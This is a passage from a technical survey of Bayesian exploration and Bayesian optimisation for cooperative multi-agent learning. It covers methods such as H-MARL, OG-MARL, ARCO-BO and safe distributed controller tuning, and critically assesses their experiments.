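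The second approximation samples a few possible environments from the current beliefs (five in the experiments) and solves each one. Suppose going left is worth −6, −3, 0, 4 and 10 in the five samples, an average of 1, and waiting is worth 2 in all of them. Waiting has the higher average, but going left is better in two of the five samples, by 2 and by 8. Knowing the true value of going left would therefore be worth $(2 + 8)/5 = 2$ on average. The robot adds this to the average for left and goes left, because the total of 3 is higher than the 2 for waiting. This method overstates the value of exploring, since a single trial rarely reveals the true value.

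### Bayesian learners in the penalty game

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier first tested their learners on the penalty game, in which two robots receive 10 for going the same way, 2 for waiting together and a penalty $k$ for going opposite ways. The rewards varied randomly around these averages. They compared their learners with three optimistic ones, which steer towards the best equilibrium, and with WoLF-PHC, a general method that does not favour any equilibrium. They scored each learner by total discounted reward, which includes losses during learning, over 30 runs.

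At $k = -20$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the optimistic learners reached a best equilibrium in almost every run, but both Bayesian learners earned clearly more reward. The sampling learner ended at a best equilibrium in 25 runs, at waiting in one, and at no equilibrium in four. The lookahead learner ended at a best equilibrium in 14 runs and at waiting in 16.

WoLF-PHC also beat the optimistic learners, and at $\gamma = 0.75$ it beat the sampling learner too. In five runs at that setting, the sampling learner failed to end at an equilibrium, meaning one robot could have gained just by switching.

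But settling on waiting can be right, as it was earlier for a team with few lifts left. At $k = -100$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, robots that expect two drops before they coordinate should wait.

The Bayesian learners mostly did so. In this version of the game, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier also gave some of them a prior that ruled out impossible rewards. With that prior, the lookahead learner settled on waiting in 22 runs and the sampling learner in 23, and both earned more than they did without it. WoLF-PHC and one optimistic learner reached a best equilibrium every time but earned much less than the Bayesian learners.

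Chalkiadakis and Boutilier also tried the sampling learner on two games with several states. In Chain World, the agents must choose the same action in four states in a row to reach a reward of 10, while another matched choice gives a reward of 2 immediately and returns them to the start. In Opt In or Out, the first agent can take a safe reward of 6 or lead both into a state where matching choices earn 10 and mismatched ones lose 10. The table shows how many of 30 runs ended at the best joint policy, with little noise in the second game.

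| Game | Discount factor | Sampling learner | WoLF-PHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain World | 0.99 | 7 | rarely reached the last state |
| Chain World | 0.75 | 3 | 2 |
| Opt In or Out | 0.99 | 18 | 1 |
| Opt In or Out | 0.75 | 15 | 17 |

The Bayesian learner explored more when later rewards counted for more, as the theory predicts. It still failed to find the best policy in most Chain World runs.

### Planning for the best plausible outcome

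Counts give no information about situations the team has not tried. With 100 states and five robots with three actions each, there are 24,300 combinations of state and joint action, and the learner has to learn each one separately. The positions and speeds of robots or cars vary continuously, so the model has to generalise between similar situations.

Sessa and colleagues do this in H-MARL, short for Hallucinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning. The agents know their reward functions but not how the environment moves from one state to the next. Each round has four steps:

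1. Fit a statistical model, such as a Gaussian process or an ensemble, to all the transitions seen so far. For each state and joint action it gives a predicted next state $\mu_t(s, \mathbf{a})$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(s, \mathbf{a})$.
2. Score each joint policy for each agent as if, at every step, the best outcome for that agent within $\beta_t$ standard deviations of the prediction will occur.
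3. Compute a coarse correlated equilibrium of the game with these optimistic scores. This uses no real trials.
4. Play one episode with the resulting policies and add the new transitions to the data.

Suppose a car is planning to merge in front of a human driver, and the model predicts that the driver will slow by 1 metre per second, with a standard deviation of 2. With $\beta_t = 1$, any change between slowing by 3 and speeding up by 1 is plausible. The car plans as if the driver will slow by 3. If the driver slows by less, the new data narrow the range, and the car no longer plans on that much slowing.

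H-MARL's optimism differs from that of learners that ignore low rewards, an idea that *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends to neural networks. H-MARL's optimism fades as data accumulate. It also concerns the environment rather than the partners' choices, so it does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In the penalty game, waiting together would still satisfy step 3.

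The theory depends on an assumption about calibration. Writing $f$ for the true transition function, the range

$$\mu_t - \beta_t\,\sigma_t \;\le\; f \;\le\; \mu_t + \beta_t\,\sigma_t$$

has to contain the truth in every state, for every joint action and in every round at once, with a high probability chosen in advance, such as 95%. Sessa and colleagues note that Gaussian processes satisfy this if $f$ is smooth in the way that the kernel assumes. Neural ensembles need a separate calibration step.

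Given this assumption, and assuming that the environment, rewards and policies change smoothly, they bound each agent's **dynamic regret**. This is the total, over all rounds, of what the agent could have gained by switching to its best policy against the others' current ones:

$$R^i(T) \le \bar{L}\, H^{1.5} \sqrt{T\, \mathcal{I}_T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how uncertain the model can remain over those rounds. For Gaussian processes with common kernels, the average regret per round falls towards zero as $T$ grows.

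The factor $\bar{L}$ can be enormous because it includes $N^{H/2}$ for $N$ agents, as well as other constants raised to the power $H$. For two agents and 150 steps, $N^{H/2}$ alone is about $4 \times 10^{22}$. The bound shows that learning eventually works, but engineers cannot use it to plan how many rounds to run.

### The driving experiments

Sessa and colleagues tested H-MARL in a driving simulator with two controlled cars and one "human-driven" car, which a traffic program steered. In one scenario a controlled car had to merge into the other's lane. In the other, the three cars met at an intersection. Episodes lasted up to 150 steps of 0.1 seconds.

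The agents already knew how their own cars move, so the Gaussian process had to learn only how the human-driven car reacts. After about 30 rounds, or 3,000 data points, H-MARL's policies did about as well as policies computed with full knowledge of the human-driven car.

The next table compares H-MARL with two methods that use the same model without optimism. One plans on the mean prediction, and the other, described as Thompson sampling, plans on outcomes drawn at random from the posterior. The figures are averages over all learning rounds, so they include the early mistakes.

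| Method | Merging: missions completed | Merging: time | Intersection: missions completed | Intersection: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 72.0% | 8.90 s | 88.8% | 9.22 s |
| Thompson sampling | 69.9% | 8.87 s | 87.4% | 9.04 s |
| H-MARL | 80.9% | 8.66 s | 91.9% | 9.02 s |

The advantage is substantial for merging and small at the intersection, where all three methods did well. In an appendix, deep Q-learning trained directly on the real simulator needed several orders of magnitude more interactions than H-MARL to reach similar rewards. This is partly because H-MARL was given the car dynamics and the rewards and had only one unknown driver to learn about, while the model-free agents had to learn everything from trials.

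The experiments do not check the calibration assumption. Sessa and colleagues fixed $\beta_t$ at 1.0, which gives intervals of one standard deviation either side of the mean. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, such an interval contains the truth only about 68% of the time for a single prediction, whereas the theorem requires all the intervals to contain the truth at once. They also replaced the search for the best plausible outcome with a choice among five sampled speeds, and used the mean prediction for the car's position. The results therefore show that an uncertainty-driven bonus helped exploration, but provide little evidence that the confidence intervals were calibrated.

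### Acting on one sampled model

Thompson sampling normally draws one complete model from the posterior and acts as if it were true until the next draw, so an unlikely but promising model is occasionally tried in full. In the driving test, the method drew a new outcome at every simulated step, so its draws did not represent one consistent driver. This may have weakened it as a baseline.

Teams can also fail when each agent draws its own model. Two robots carrying a crate may drop it if going left around a pillar is best in one robot's model and going right is best in the other's, even though each robot acts correctly on its own model. If the robots share random numbers, they draw the same model and avoid this problem. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) analyses such a scheme for $m$ agents that choose among the same $K$ options and pool their results. Each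 agent's regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{KT/m} + K$, so four times as many agents halve the first term. However, these agents only share information, and one agent's choice does not affect another's reward.

In games where the actions do interact, Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, studied a central learner that draws one table of payoffs, computes an equilibrium of it and plays that equilibrium for both sides. The total gap from equilibrium grows as $\sqrt{T}$, or only as $\log T$ if neither side needs to randomise at the equilibrium. They assume the game has a single equilibrium, so the result does not cover the penalty game. They also cite an earlier proof that Thompson sampling can keep losing at a constant rate against an opponent whose play prevents it from learning the payoffs.

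According to *Randomized Exploration in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the theory of multi-agent posterior sampling remained underexplored, and most newer guarantees apply to settings with opponents or simple one-step choices.

### When each agent keeps its own model

H-MARL needs a central computer that sees all the data. Wendl's *OG-MARL* instead gives every agent its own Gaussian process model. Each agent sees the global state but only its own action. After an episode, neighbouring agents repeatedly average their model parameters, which is called gossiping. Wendl proves that with enough rounds of averaging, every agent ends up with the model that the pooled data would have produced.

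Each agent adds to its reward a bonus proportional to the model's standard deviation. The proof bounds the team's total shortfall from the best joint policy, which is a stronger target than an equilibrium. The bound grows in proportion to the number of agents, apart from a term for how hard the environment is to learn. But the proof assumes that the agents find the best joint policy for these optimistic rewards, a search that teams usually fail at.

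In the experiment, five agents moved to goals worth 0.1, 0.5 or 1. After 100 episodes, the agents with shared models earned far more than agents that learned alone without a model. The comparison is not quite even, because the model-based agents made ten learning updates per step and the others made one. If the bonus was too small, the agents left good goals undiscovered, and if it was too large, learning was delayed. Wendl tuned the size of the bonus, although the theory gives a formula for it.

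OG-MARL also assumes that each agent's action adds a separate effect to the next state. This suits agents moving to different goals but fails for the crate, where the effect of one robot rising quickly depends on whether the other does the same.

Dixit, Airiau and Tumer (2020), in *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models*, model the team's reward instead of the environment's movement. In their task, a point of interest on a map counts only if several rovers observe it at once, so a lone rover at the right place earns nothing. Each rover therefore asks its model what the team would earn if $n$ more rovers were there, and receives the bonus

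$$\frac{\hat{G} + \alpha\,\hat{\sigma} - G}{n}$$

where $\hat{G}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the model's estimate and standard deviation for the imagined team, $G$ is the actual team reward, and $\alpha$ sets the level of optimism. Suppose a place needs three rovers, nobody has tried it, and the model gives an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. With $\alpha = 1$ and two imagined partners, a lone rover earns a bonus of 0.6 for being there, which makes it more likely that real partners will meet it there.

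Dixit and colleagues tested this on a map with an inner ring of points worth 5 each and an outer ring of points worth 15. Rovers that could calculate the true reward for imagined partners settled on the inner ring, because any rover that left its team lowered the team's reward. Rovers with the uncertain model took longer to learn but moved to the outer ring. When the inner ring was worth more, they explored the outer one and then returned to the inner one.

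In a further test, the method still worked when a point needed nine rovers at once, while a neural-network model of the reward failed when a point needed more than two. However, Dixit and colleagues clipped the standard deviation used in the bonus to between 0.4 and 1.2 for stability, so the bonus no longer reflects the model's actual confidence.

### Hidden states

If the agents cannot see the full state, they have to infer it while they learn how the environment works. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (Amato and Oliehoek, 2014) treats the Dirichlet counts as part of the hidden state. Learning then becomes a planning problem with infinitely many states, and the team plans by simulating possible futures.

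The search becomes less reliable as the team grows because it has to try every joint action at least a few times and simulate the joint observation that actually occurs often enough to keep its estimate of the hidden state accurate. Amato and Oliehoek reduce both demands by keeping separate statistics for small groups of agents. In a team that fights fires, for example, the reward depends on how much water reaches each house, so only the agents near a house affect that part of the value. They assume that the agents share all observations instantly and without error, which makes the problem easier than a Dec-POMDP.

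In *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) train policies on recorded data consisting of each agent's observations, the joint actions and the shared reward, without access to the true state. A network estimates the state from the agents' joint history. An ensemble of models approximates the posterior, and the policies train in environments drawn from it, with a critic that takes the estimated state as input. Once trained, each policy uses only its own agent's history.

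On simulated walking and running robots, with control split between agents, this method scored highest in eight of 12 settings and second in the other four. Its advantage was large on some poor data. On records of a hopping robot acting at random, it scored 31.2, against 17.0 for MOMA-PPO, the earlier world-model method from Barde's thesis. On expert records of two robots, copying the recorded behaviour outperformed it.

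Xiong and colleagues also measure the distance between the learned models and the true environment, and prove that a smaller distance gives a tighter limit on the reward the team can lose. The limit is loose unless the models are very accurate. With a discount factor of 0.99 and data that cover everything the policies do, a distance of 0.01 still gives a limit at about 80% of its largest possible value, and reducing it to 10% requires a distance of about 0.0001.

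An engineer also cannot observe the distance directly. The models' prediction error on held-out data includes the environment's randomness, which is unknown, so the method tracks only how much the error changes. From this an engineer can tell when more data have stopped helping, but not whether the resulting model is good.

### Priors over partners

Enough varied data usually correct a wrong prior about the environment. Wrong beliefs about partners are harder to correct, because a learner can never come to believe in a type of partner that its prior excludes.

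Suppose robot 1 assumes that its partner is one of two types. Type A rises quickly in 90% of lifts and type B in 20%. If robot 1 starts by treating the types as equally likely, one quick lift raises its probability for type A to 82%. But suppose the real partner rises quickly in 60% of lifts, which matches neither type. After 100 lifts, 60 of them quick, robot 1 is 99.9% sure that its partner is type A and expects a quick lift 90% of the time instead of the true 60%.

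In *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025), an agent joins an existing team and uses its own partial observations to estimate the probability of each team and task it already knows. It then mixes the policies it learned for each in proportion to these probabilities. A recurrent network trained on past encounters replaces the exact Bayesian update, which lets the method handle grids with almost a million states. The method does not try to adapt to new kinds of team.

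A wider prior may still leave out the partner's actual policy when the partner is also a Bayesian learner, because each robot's policy then depends on its beliefs about the other's. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recounts, Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game come close to an equilibrium if each gives some probability to the others' actual policies. The **grain of truth problem** is to find a large set of policies that also contains the best replies of learners whose priors cover that set.

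*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a set of policies that includes every computable policy and the optimal policies for agents whose beliefs range over that set. Agents that plan optimally under their beliefs may still never learn to act well if the environment is also unknown, but agents that use Thompson sampling converge to approximate equilibria. These results are theoretical, and practical learners still rely on simple models such as Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's counts of other agents' actions.

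### Computing cost and team size

Exact Bayesian planning must account for every way the beliefs might change. *EUBRL* (2025), which studies single agents, describes this as typically intractable and uses a common shortcut that holds the beliefs fixed during planning. The resulting plan leaves out the value of learning, so methods that use this shortcut need another incentive to explore, usually an uncertainty bonus. The bonus reintroduces a weight that has to be tuned.

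The approximate methods take little computing time by engineering standards. In the games with several states, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's sampling learner took about 0.15 milliseconds per decision, 8 to 24 times as long as WoLF-PHC. Their lookahead learner took about half a millisecond in the one-state game. These times are negligible compared with those of a lift or a flow simulation, but the games were tiny. Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, since the standard calculation takes about eight times as long when the data double. H-MARL adds a full round of multi-agent training inside its model before every real episode.

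The evidence also comes from small teams. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, Sessa and colleagues, and Abe and colleagues all worked with two agents, and Wendl worked with five. Dixit and colleagues used ten rovers in their first test, but their model predicts only the reward, and each rover learns its own movements by ordinary reinforcement learning.

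## Bayesian optimisation of multi-agent designs

Bayesian learners use probabilities to explore while they learn how to act. When a task needs only a good set of fixed settings, Bayesian optimisation can use similar probabilities to choose which settings to test next. The ARCO-BO paper favours this approach for expensive design tasks.

Take the crate design from the first section, with its grip width, wrist stiffness and speed, and let its score be the crate's largest tilt during one lift, in millimetres, so that lower is better. The search then has five steps:

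1. Test a few designs spread over the allowed range.
2. Fit a **surrogate**, a statistical model that predicts the score of every untested design and attaches an error bar. Most methods use a Gaussian process, which the section on calibrated uncertainty introduced.
3. Rate many candidate designs with an **acquisition function**, a formula that turns each prediction and its error bar into one number. This step uses only the surrogate, so it costs no lifts.
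4. Carry out a real lift with the highest-rated candidate.
5. Add the result to the data, refit the surrogate and go back to step 3 until the budget runs out. The answer is the best design tested.

### Expected improvement

A standard acquisition function is **expected improvement**. If the best score so far is $f^*$ and a new design scores $y$, the improvement is $f^* - y$, or zero if the new design is no better. The surrogate gives a normal distribution for $y$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and averaging the improvement over that distribution gives

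$$\text{EI} = (f^* - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{f^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density. Designs can earn a high value through a good predicted score or through a wide error bar.

Suppose the best tilt so far is 10 mm. Design A lies in an untried region, and design B is a small change to the current best.

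| Design | Predicted tilt | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0.80 |
| B | 9.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

B is almost certain to improve on the current best score of 10 mm by about 0.5 mm. A has only an even chance of improving on it, but its average gain when it does is 1.6 mm. A's expected improvement is therefore about 0.8 mm, so the rule selects A. If A scores 9 mm, B's expected improvement drops to almost zero. If A scores 12 mm, the best score stays at 10 mm and B is next, provided that A's result barely changes the prediction for B.

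Now suppose the surrogate wrongly estimates A's standard deviation as 0.5. A's expected improvement falls to 0.20, so the rule tests B instead and may never test A. The rule chooses B whenever the estimate is below about 1.25.

An error that affects every design equally can also change the choice. If the surrogate halves both standard deviations, A's expected improvement falls to 0.40 while B's stays at 0.50. Tuning the weight on the standard deviation in EMAX's exploration bonus can compensate for such an error, but expected improvement has no such weight, so it needs error bars of the right size. An overconfident surrogate leads the search to keep testing small changes to familiar designs, while an underconfident one leads it to use too many lifts on designs that are unlikely to do well. Each wasted lift uses 5% of a 20-lift budget.

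### Sharing proposals between laboratories

If a design includes the settings of both robots and each lift returns one score, ordinary Bayesian optimisation can handle the whole team. The surrogate takes all the settings as input and a central computer picks the whole combination, so neither robot has to predict what its partner will do. In the penalty game, where independent learners often settle on waiting, a central search could try all nine joint actions in nine lifts. Two of those lifts would drop the crate, and if the rewards contained no noise, the nine scores would show which combinations earn 10. The drawback is that the number of settings grows with the team.

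The agents in ARCO-BO, by contrast, are separate laboratories or simulators, each with its own function to optimise. The method builds on Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative and Distributed Bayesian Optimization via Consensus*. In their scheme, each laboratory fits a surrogate to its own results and picks its best candidate. The laboratories then send each other these candidates, and laboratory $k$ tests a weighted average of all of them:

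$$x_k^{\text{new}} = \sum_{j} w_{kj}\, x_j$$

The weights start out equal and shift in even steps until each laboratory follows only its own candidate. If one laboratory proposes a grip width of 40 cm and another proposes 60 cm, both test 50 cm in the first round. With the same proposals halfway through the budget, they would test 45 and 55 cm, and at the end 40 and 60 cm. The laboratories use each other's proposals early on, when each has little data, and later adapt to their own conditions.

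The laboratories never reveal their scores, which matters to companies that guard their results, and they can exchange candidates without a central server. Yue and colleagues prove that each laboratory's average shortfall from its best design shrinks towards zero as the number of tests grows. In their sensor-design problem, which used simulated laboratories, collaborating clearly beat working alone.

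*Collaborative and Federated Black-box Optimization* (2024) calls it inefficient for all agents to run the same experiment. With equal starting weights, all agents do this in the first round, although the laboratories apply the shared design to different functions.

Averaging also assumes that good designs lie close together. If one laboratory's best route passes a metre to the left of a pillar and another's passes a metre to the right, the average route runs into the pillar.

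### What ARCO-BO adds

Wang and colleagues change the consensus scheme in three ways. The first is to give more weight to similar agents. ARCO-BO scores the similarity of agents $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\rho_{ij} + 1}{2} \times \exp\!\big(-\lambda\,\lVert x_i^* - x_j^* \rVert^2\big)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two surrogates' predictions over a common set of test points, and $x_i^*$ is the test point where agent $i$'s surrogate predicts the lowest score. They set $\lambda$ so that the second factor is 0.1 when the two predicted optima are 10% of the allowed range apart. At 5% the factor is 0.56, and at 20% it is 0.0001. Multiplying the two factors means that agents share little unless their functions have similar shapes and nearby optima.

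The weights then combine these similarities with a preference for working alone that strengthens over time:

$$W = \gamma S + (1-\gamma) I, \qquad \gamma = e^{-\alpha t/T}$$

Here $S$ is the table of similarities, $I$ gives each agent full weight on its own candidate, $t$ is the current round out of $T$, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly sharing fades. A final rescaling makes each agent's weights sum to 1.

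Their first test problem uses three variants of a curve called the Sasena function, with lowest points near 8.1, 1.7 and 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 10. The second and third curves have a correlation of 0.77, which gives a first factor of 0.885. Their optima are 3% of the range apart, which gives a second factor of 0.81. If the surrogates matched the true curves, the similarity between the second and third would be 0.72. Agent 2 would start with 58% of its weight on its own candidate and 42% on agent 3's, and agent 1 would work alone. If the agents instead gave equal weight to all three optima, they would all test 3.9, where agent 1's curve is close to its highest.

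The similarity score uses the surrogates' predictions but not their error bars. Sharing is also strongest at the start, when each agent in this problem has only three results and the estimated similarity is least reliable.

The second change concerns unequal budgets. Agent $i$, with a budget of $B_i$ tests, proposes a design only every $\tau_i$ rounds:

$$\tau_i = \left\lfloor \frac{B_{\max}}{B_i} \right\rfloor$$

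An agent with 10 tests, working with one that has 30, tests in every third round and so benefits from what the others learn throughout the run. Because intervals are rounded down to whole rounds, an agent with 20 tests gets an interval of 1, so it uses up its budget in 20 rounds and misses the last 10.

Third, agents average only the variables they have in common. If both laboratories can change the grip width but only one can adjust the wrist stiffness, they average the width and use the stiffness that the one laboratory proposed. However, that laboratory chose the stiffness to suit its original width, so the stiffness may suit the averaged width less well.

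ARCO-BO is less private than plain consensus because its agents exchange their surrogates' predictions and estimated optima as well as their candidates. In the journal version, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can reveal rough trends in an agent's results.

### How well it works

They measured **final regret**, the gap between the best design an agent found and the true optimum, as a fraction of the function's range and averaged over the agents. A regret of zero means that every agent found the optimum. Ackley is a standard test function with many local dips. The borehole problem uses an eight-variable formula for water flow through a borehole, and the wing-weight problem uses a ten-variable formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. The agents share five of the variables in each. They ran each method 50 times on the Sasena and Ackley problems and 20 times on the two engineering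 problems.

| Problem | Agents | Separate optimisation | Plain consensus | ARCO-BO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasena, one variable | 3 | 0.0000 | 0.0483 | 0.0000 |
| Ackley, two variables | 6 | 0.0169 | 0.0929 | 0.0145 |
| Ackley, unequal budgets | 6 | 0.0143 | not tested | 0.0125 |
| Ackley, one shared variable | 6 | 0.0186 | not tested | 0.0145 |
| Borehole | 5 | 0.0018 | not tested | 0.0008 |
| Wing weight | 4 | 0.0274 | not tested | 0.0026 |

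The clearest result is that careless sharing hurts performance. On the Ackley function, plain consensus ended with more than five times the regret of agents that worked alone, and it was the only method that missed the optimum on the Sasena function.

The evidence that ARCO-BO finds better designs than separate optimisation is weaker. On the main Ackley problem the gap is 0.0024, but the standard deviation between runs is about 0.016, so each average is uncertain by about 0.002. Separate optimisation also did no worse when three of the six agents had half the budget (0.0143 against 0.0169), which suggests that the extra tests helped little on this problem.

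ARCO-BO's advantage on Ackley is mostly speed. Over the first five tests, a tenth of each run, the average gap to the optimum was 0.20 for ARCO-BO and 0.28 for separate optimisation. Plain consensus was almost as quick, at 0.21, but the averaging that helped it at the start held it back later.

Final regret improves most on Wing weight. The standard deviation for separate optimisation was 0.058, twice the average, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of the difference. According to the journal version, the agent with only 10 tests in particular could not escape poor regions on its own. Borrowing information from partners with more tests should help most in this situation.

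Both engineering formulas rise or fall steadily with nearly every variable, so the best design lies at or near a corner of the allowed range. Problems with the optimum in the middle of the range could be harder. The formulas also take almost no time to compute. Wang and colleagues describe their experiments as proof-of-concept studies.

As noted in the first section, the baselines included no reinforcement learning method, so the experiments did not test the criticism of MARL. The omission is understandable, because testing a fixed design involves no sequence of decisions for a policy to learn. The experiments also did not check calibration. In the Sasena and Ackley problems, every Gaussian process used the same fixed length scale of 0.5, and the reported measures cover design quality and search speed, but not how often the error bars contained the true score.

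The journal version narrows the criticism. It no longer mentions calibrated uncertainty and says only that a focus on maximising reward differs from the sample-efficient exploration that expensive problems require. The preprint even ends by suggesting that reinforcement learning could adjust the consensus weights.

### When the design is the team

Bayesian optimisation can also choose the members of a team. *Bayesian Optimization Framework for Efficient Fleet Design in Autonomous Multi-Robot Exploration* (2024) uses it to choose a mix of robots that balances performance against cost. The robots learn to explore through MARL, and different mixes learn different behaviour, so each candidate fleet needs compute-intensive training. Bayesian optimisation selects which fleets to train.

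Choosing language models for a team is a similar problem. *MALBO* (Sabbatella, 2025) assigned models to three roles in a research team: a manager, a search agent and a reformulator that writes up the answer. Ten candidate models gave 1,000 possible teams. The paper represented each model as five numbers (three benchmark scores and two prices), so that similar models lie close together. One Gaussian process predicted a team's accuracy and another its cost.

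Usually no single team is best on both accuracy and cost. The acquisition function therefore estimates how far a candidate would push out the frontier of teams that no other team beats on both. The method uses this estimate to choose an ideal list of numbers for each role, then picks the real model nearest to it.

Sabbatella tested 15 random teams and then 15 that the optimiser chose, each on ten tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The average cost per evaluation fell from $0.49 to $0.27, while average accuracy stayed about the same (24.7% and 22.7%).

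The thesis also reports a team that matched the 50% accuracy of using DeepSeek-V3 in all three roles and cost 66% less. All three teams that reached 50%, including this one, came from the random phase. The final frontier has three teams. The cheapest solved no tasks and includes a model that the optimiser never chose, so it must also have come from the random phase. The guided search can therefore have contributed only the middle team, which reached 40% accuracy at $0.14.

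Ten tasks also give a very noisy score. A team that solves 30% of such tasks in the long run would solve at least five out of ten about 15% of the time. A surrogate that doesn't account for this noise will overestimate teams that got lucky.

Jehle and Zehle (2026), in *Design and Tuning of Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Evolutionary Optimization*, search over team structures, which specify how many agents there are and who passes work to whom. At each step, their method produces 50 candidate structures by slightly changing earlier ones or combining two of them. A Gaussian process rates the candidates by expected improvement. Only the highest-rated candidate is fully evaluated, after a language model has given each agent a role and instructions.

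The Gaussian process's kernel has to compare diagrams. Jehle and Zehle count the edits that turn one diagram into another, divide by the total number of agents and links in both, and subtract the result from 1. A chain of three agents has two links and a chain of four has three, so the two diagrams have 12 agents and links in total. Turning one into the other takes two edits, so their similarity is $1 - 2/12$, or 0.83.

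On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the team that the search found solved 41.0% of tasks on average. A hand-designed team of planner, executor and validator solved 39.3%, and a single agent solved 36.7%. Counting each of the 775 different tasks once, the new team solved five more tasks than the hand-designed one. On a second benchmark, the agents prepared data tables for a prediction model called TabPFN. The new team beat the other agent systems, but TabPFN did about as well on the raw data with no agents.

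The experiments don't separate the contribution of Bayesian selection from that of the evolutionary search, because no baseline selected candidates at random or with a language model.

The error bars were also partly invalid. The similarity measure does not always satisfy the conditions for a Gaussian process, so the formulas sometimes returned a negative variance, which the program replaced with a value close to zero. If a design's predicted score equals the current best and its standard deviation is zero, its expected improvement is zero, even when its true score is very uncertain. Jehle and Zehle acknowledge that this biased the search towards structures unlike those already tested.

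### Tuning controllers without crashing

In *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) study a problem much closer to cooperative MARL than ARCO-BO's. All the agents act in the same system and receive the same score, which depends on everyone's settings, but each agent knows only its own settings and those of its neighbours. The agents must tune their settings without any test scoring below a safety threshold.

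Each agent fits a Gaussian process and treats a setting as safe only if the bottom of its confidence interval is above the threshold:

$$\mu - \beta\sigma \ge h$$

Suppose a score of −1 means a crash and $\beta$ is 2. A setting with a predicted score of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a lower limit of −0.8, so the agents are allowed to test it. If the standard deviation were 0.3, the limit would be −1.2 and they would not be allowed to. Each agent considers the safe settings that might be the best or might reveal further safe settings, and picks the one whose score is most uncertain.

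As is common in MARL, an agent's score can change even if it and its neighbours change nothing, because agents outside its neighbourhood keep changing their settings. Tokmak and colleagues handle this by adding the round number as an input to each Gaussian process, so that the process can learn how the score drifts and predict it one round ahead.

The other difficulty is that an agent could keep proposing a pair of settings that is never tested, because its neighbour keeps choosing a different value. To prevent this, the agents take turns as the "expert", which sets its neighbours' values for one round.

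In a simulated test with eight agents, the full method improved the score more than versions without the round number or without communication, and it never crossed the safety threshold in 50 rounds. A fifth of possible settings were unsafe, so random choices would have crossed the threshold about ten times. The method also tuned one setting for each of four vehicles following a leader, over 50 simulated two-minute drives. The vehicles kept their distance better at the end than at the start and never crossed the threshold.

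The safety guarantee depends on an assumed limit on how strongly the score can vary. Tokmak and colleagues could choose a suitable limit for the artificial tests because they built the functions themselves. For the vehicles they set it to 5, and an engineer with a new system would also have to guess. If the guess is too low, the intervals are too narrow, which can cause a crash here and would waste a test in ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

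They criticise reinforcement learning for similar reasons to Wang and colleagues, and also for its lack of safety guarantees. Like Wang and colleagues, they compare their method only with variants of itself.

### Limits

A Gaussian process predicts the score of an untested design from the scores of similar ones, but with many variables hardly any two designs are similar. Suppose every variable runs from 0 to 1 and the length scale is 0.5. At a typical distance between two random designs, the correlation between their scores is 0.51 with two variables, 0.04 with ten and practically zero with 100. A longer length scale raises these correlations, but it is only justified if the score changes that slowly.

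More agents usually mean more variables. When Tokmak and colleagues let all eight agents communicate, each had to model all eight settings. The agents failed to explore because they had to search such a coarse grid, even though modelling every setting should have helped. A grid of a million points allows 100 values for each of three settings, but only five or six for each of eight.

ARCO-BO's similarity score has a related weakness. It locates each agent's optimum among 50 test points per variable, so with ten variables there are 500 points. If every variable runs from 0 to 1, even neighbouring points are about 0.5 apart, which makes the second factor in the formula almost zero. Two agents would then share information only if their surrogates' optima fell on exactly the same test point. This may happen often on the wing-weight problem, because the optima lie near the same corner.

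Nambiraja and Pedrielli (2024), in *Multi Agent Rollout for Bayesian Optimization*, say that Bayesian optimisation still struggles on large problems where the objective behaves differently across regions of the design space. Recent remedies divide the space into regions and search the promising ones first, or plan several tests ahead. Expected improvement accounts only for the next test, so a test that is unlikely to beat the current best scores low even if its result would show which region to search next.

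Gaussian processes slow down quickly as data accumulate. A refit that takes a millisecond with 50 results would take more than two hours with 10,000. Approximations reduce this time, but an engineer who can run 10,000 tests has less need for a method that chooses each one carefully.

Each simulated drive in the vehicle test had 1,200 control steps, so 50 evaluations used 60,000 steps but produced only 50 numbers. A reinforcement learner could have learned from every step. The lost information hardly matters when there are only four settings to tune, but 50 numbers would be too few to train a policy network like the one in the wing study.

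The leader in the vehicle test also held a constant speed of 30 metres per second. The followers' controllers react to the distances between vehicles, but settings tuned for a steady leader may work poorly, or even be unsafe, behind one that brakes hard.

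## Reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation on the same problems

ARCO-BO's experiments include no reinforcement learner, so they don't show how Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning compare on the same task. In *Dependency Structure Search Bayesian Optimization for Decision Making Models*, Rajpal, Tran and colleagues (2023) used Bayesian optimisation to choose the weights of a team's policy networks and compared the result with MARL. In their method, DSS-GP-UCB, each design is a full set of policy weights, scored by the total reward the team earns in one episode.

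### A policy small enough to search

Rajpal and colleagues target devices with little memory, so they keep every policy under 500 weights. Their main policy consists of small neural networks that do two jobs.

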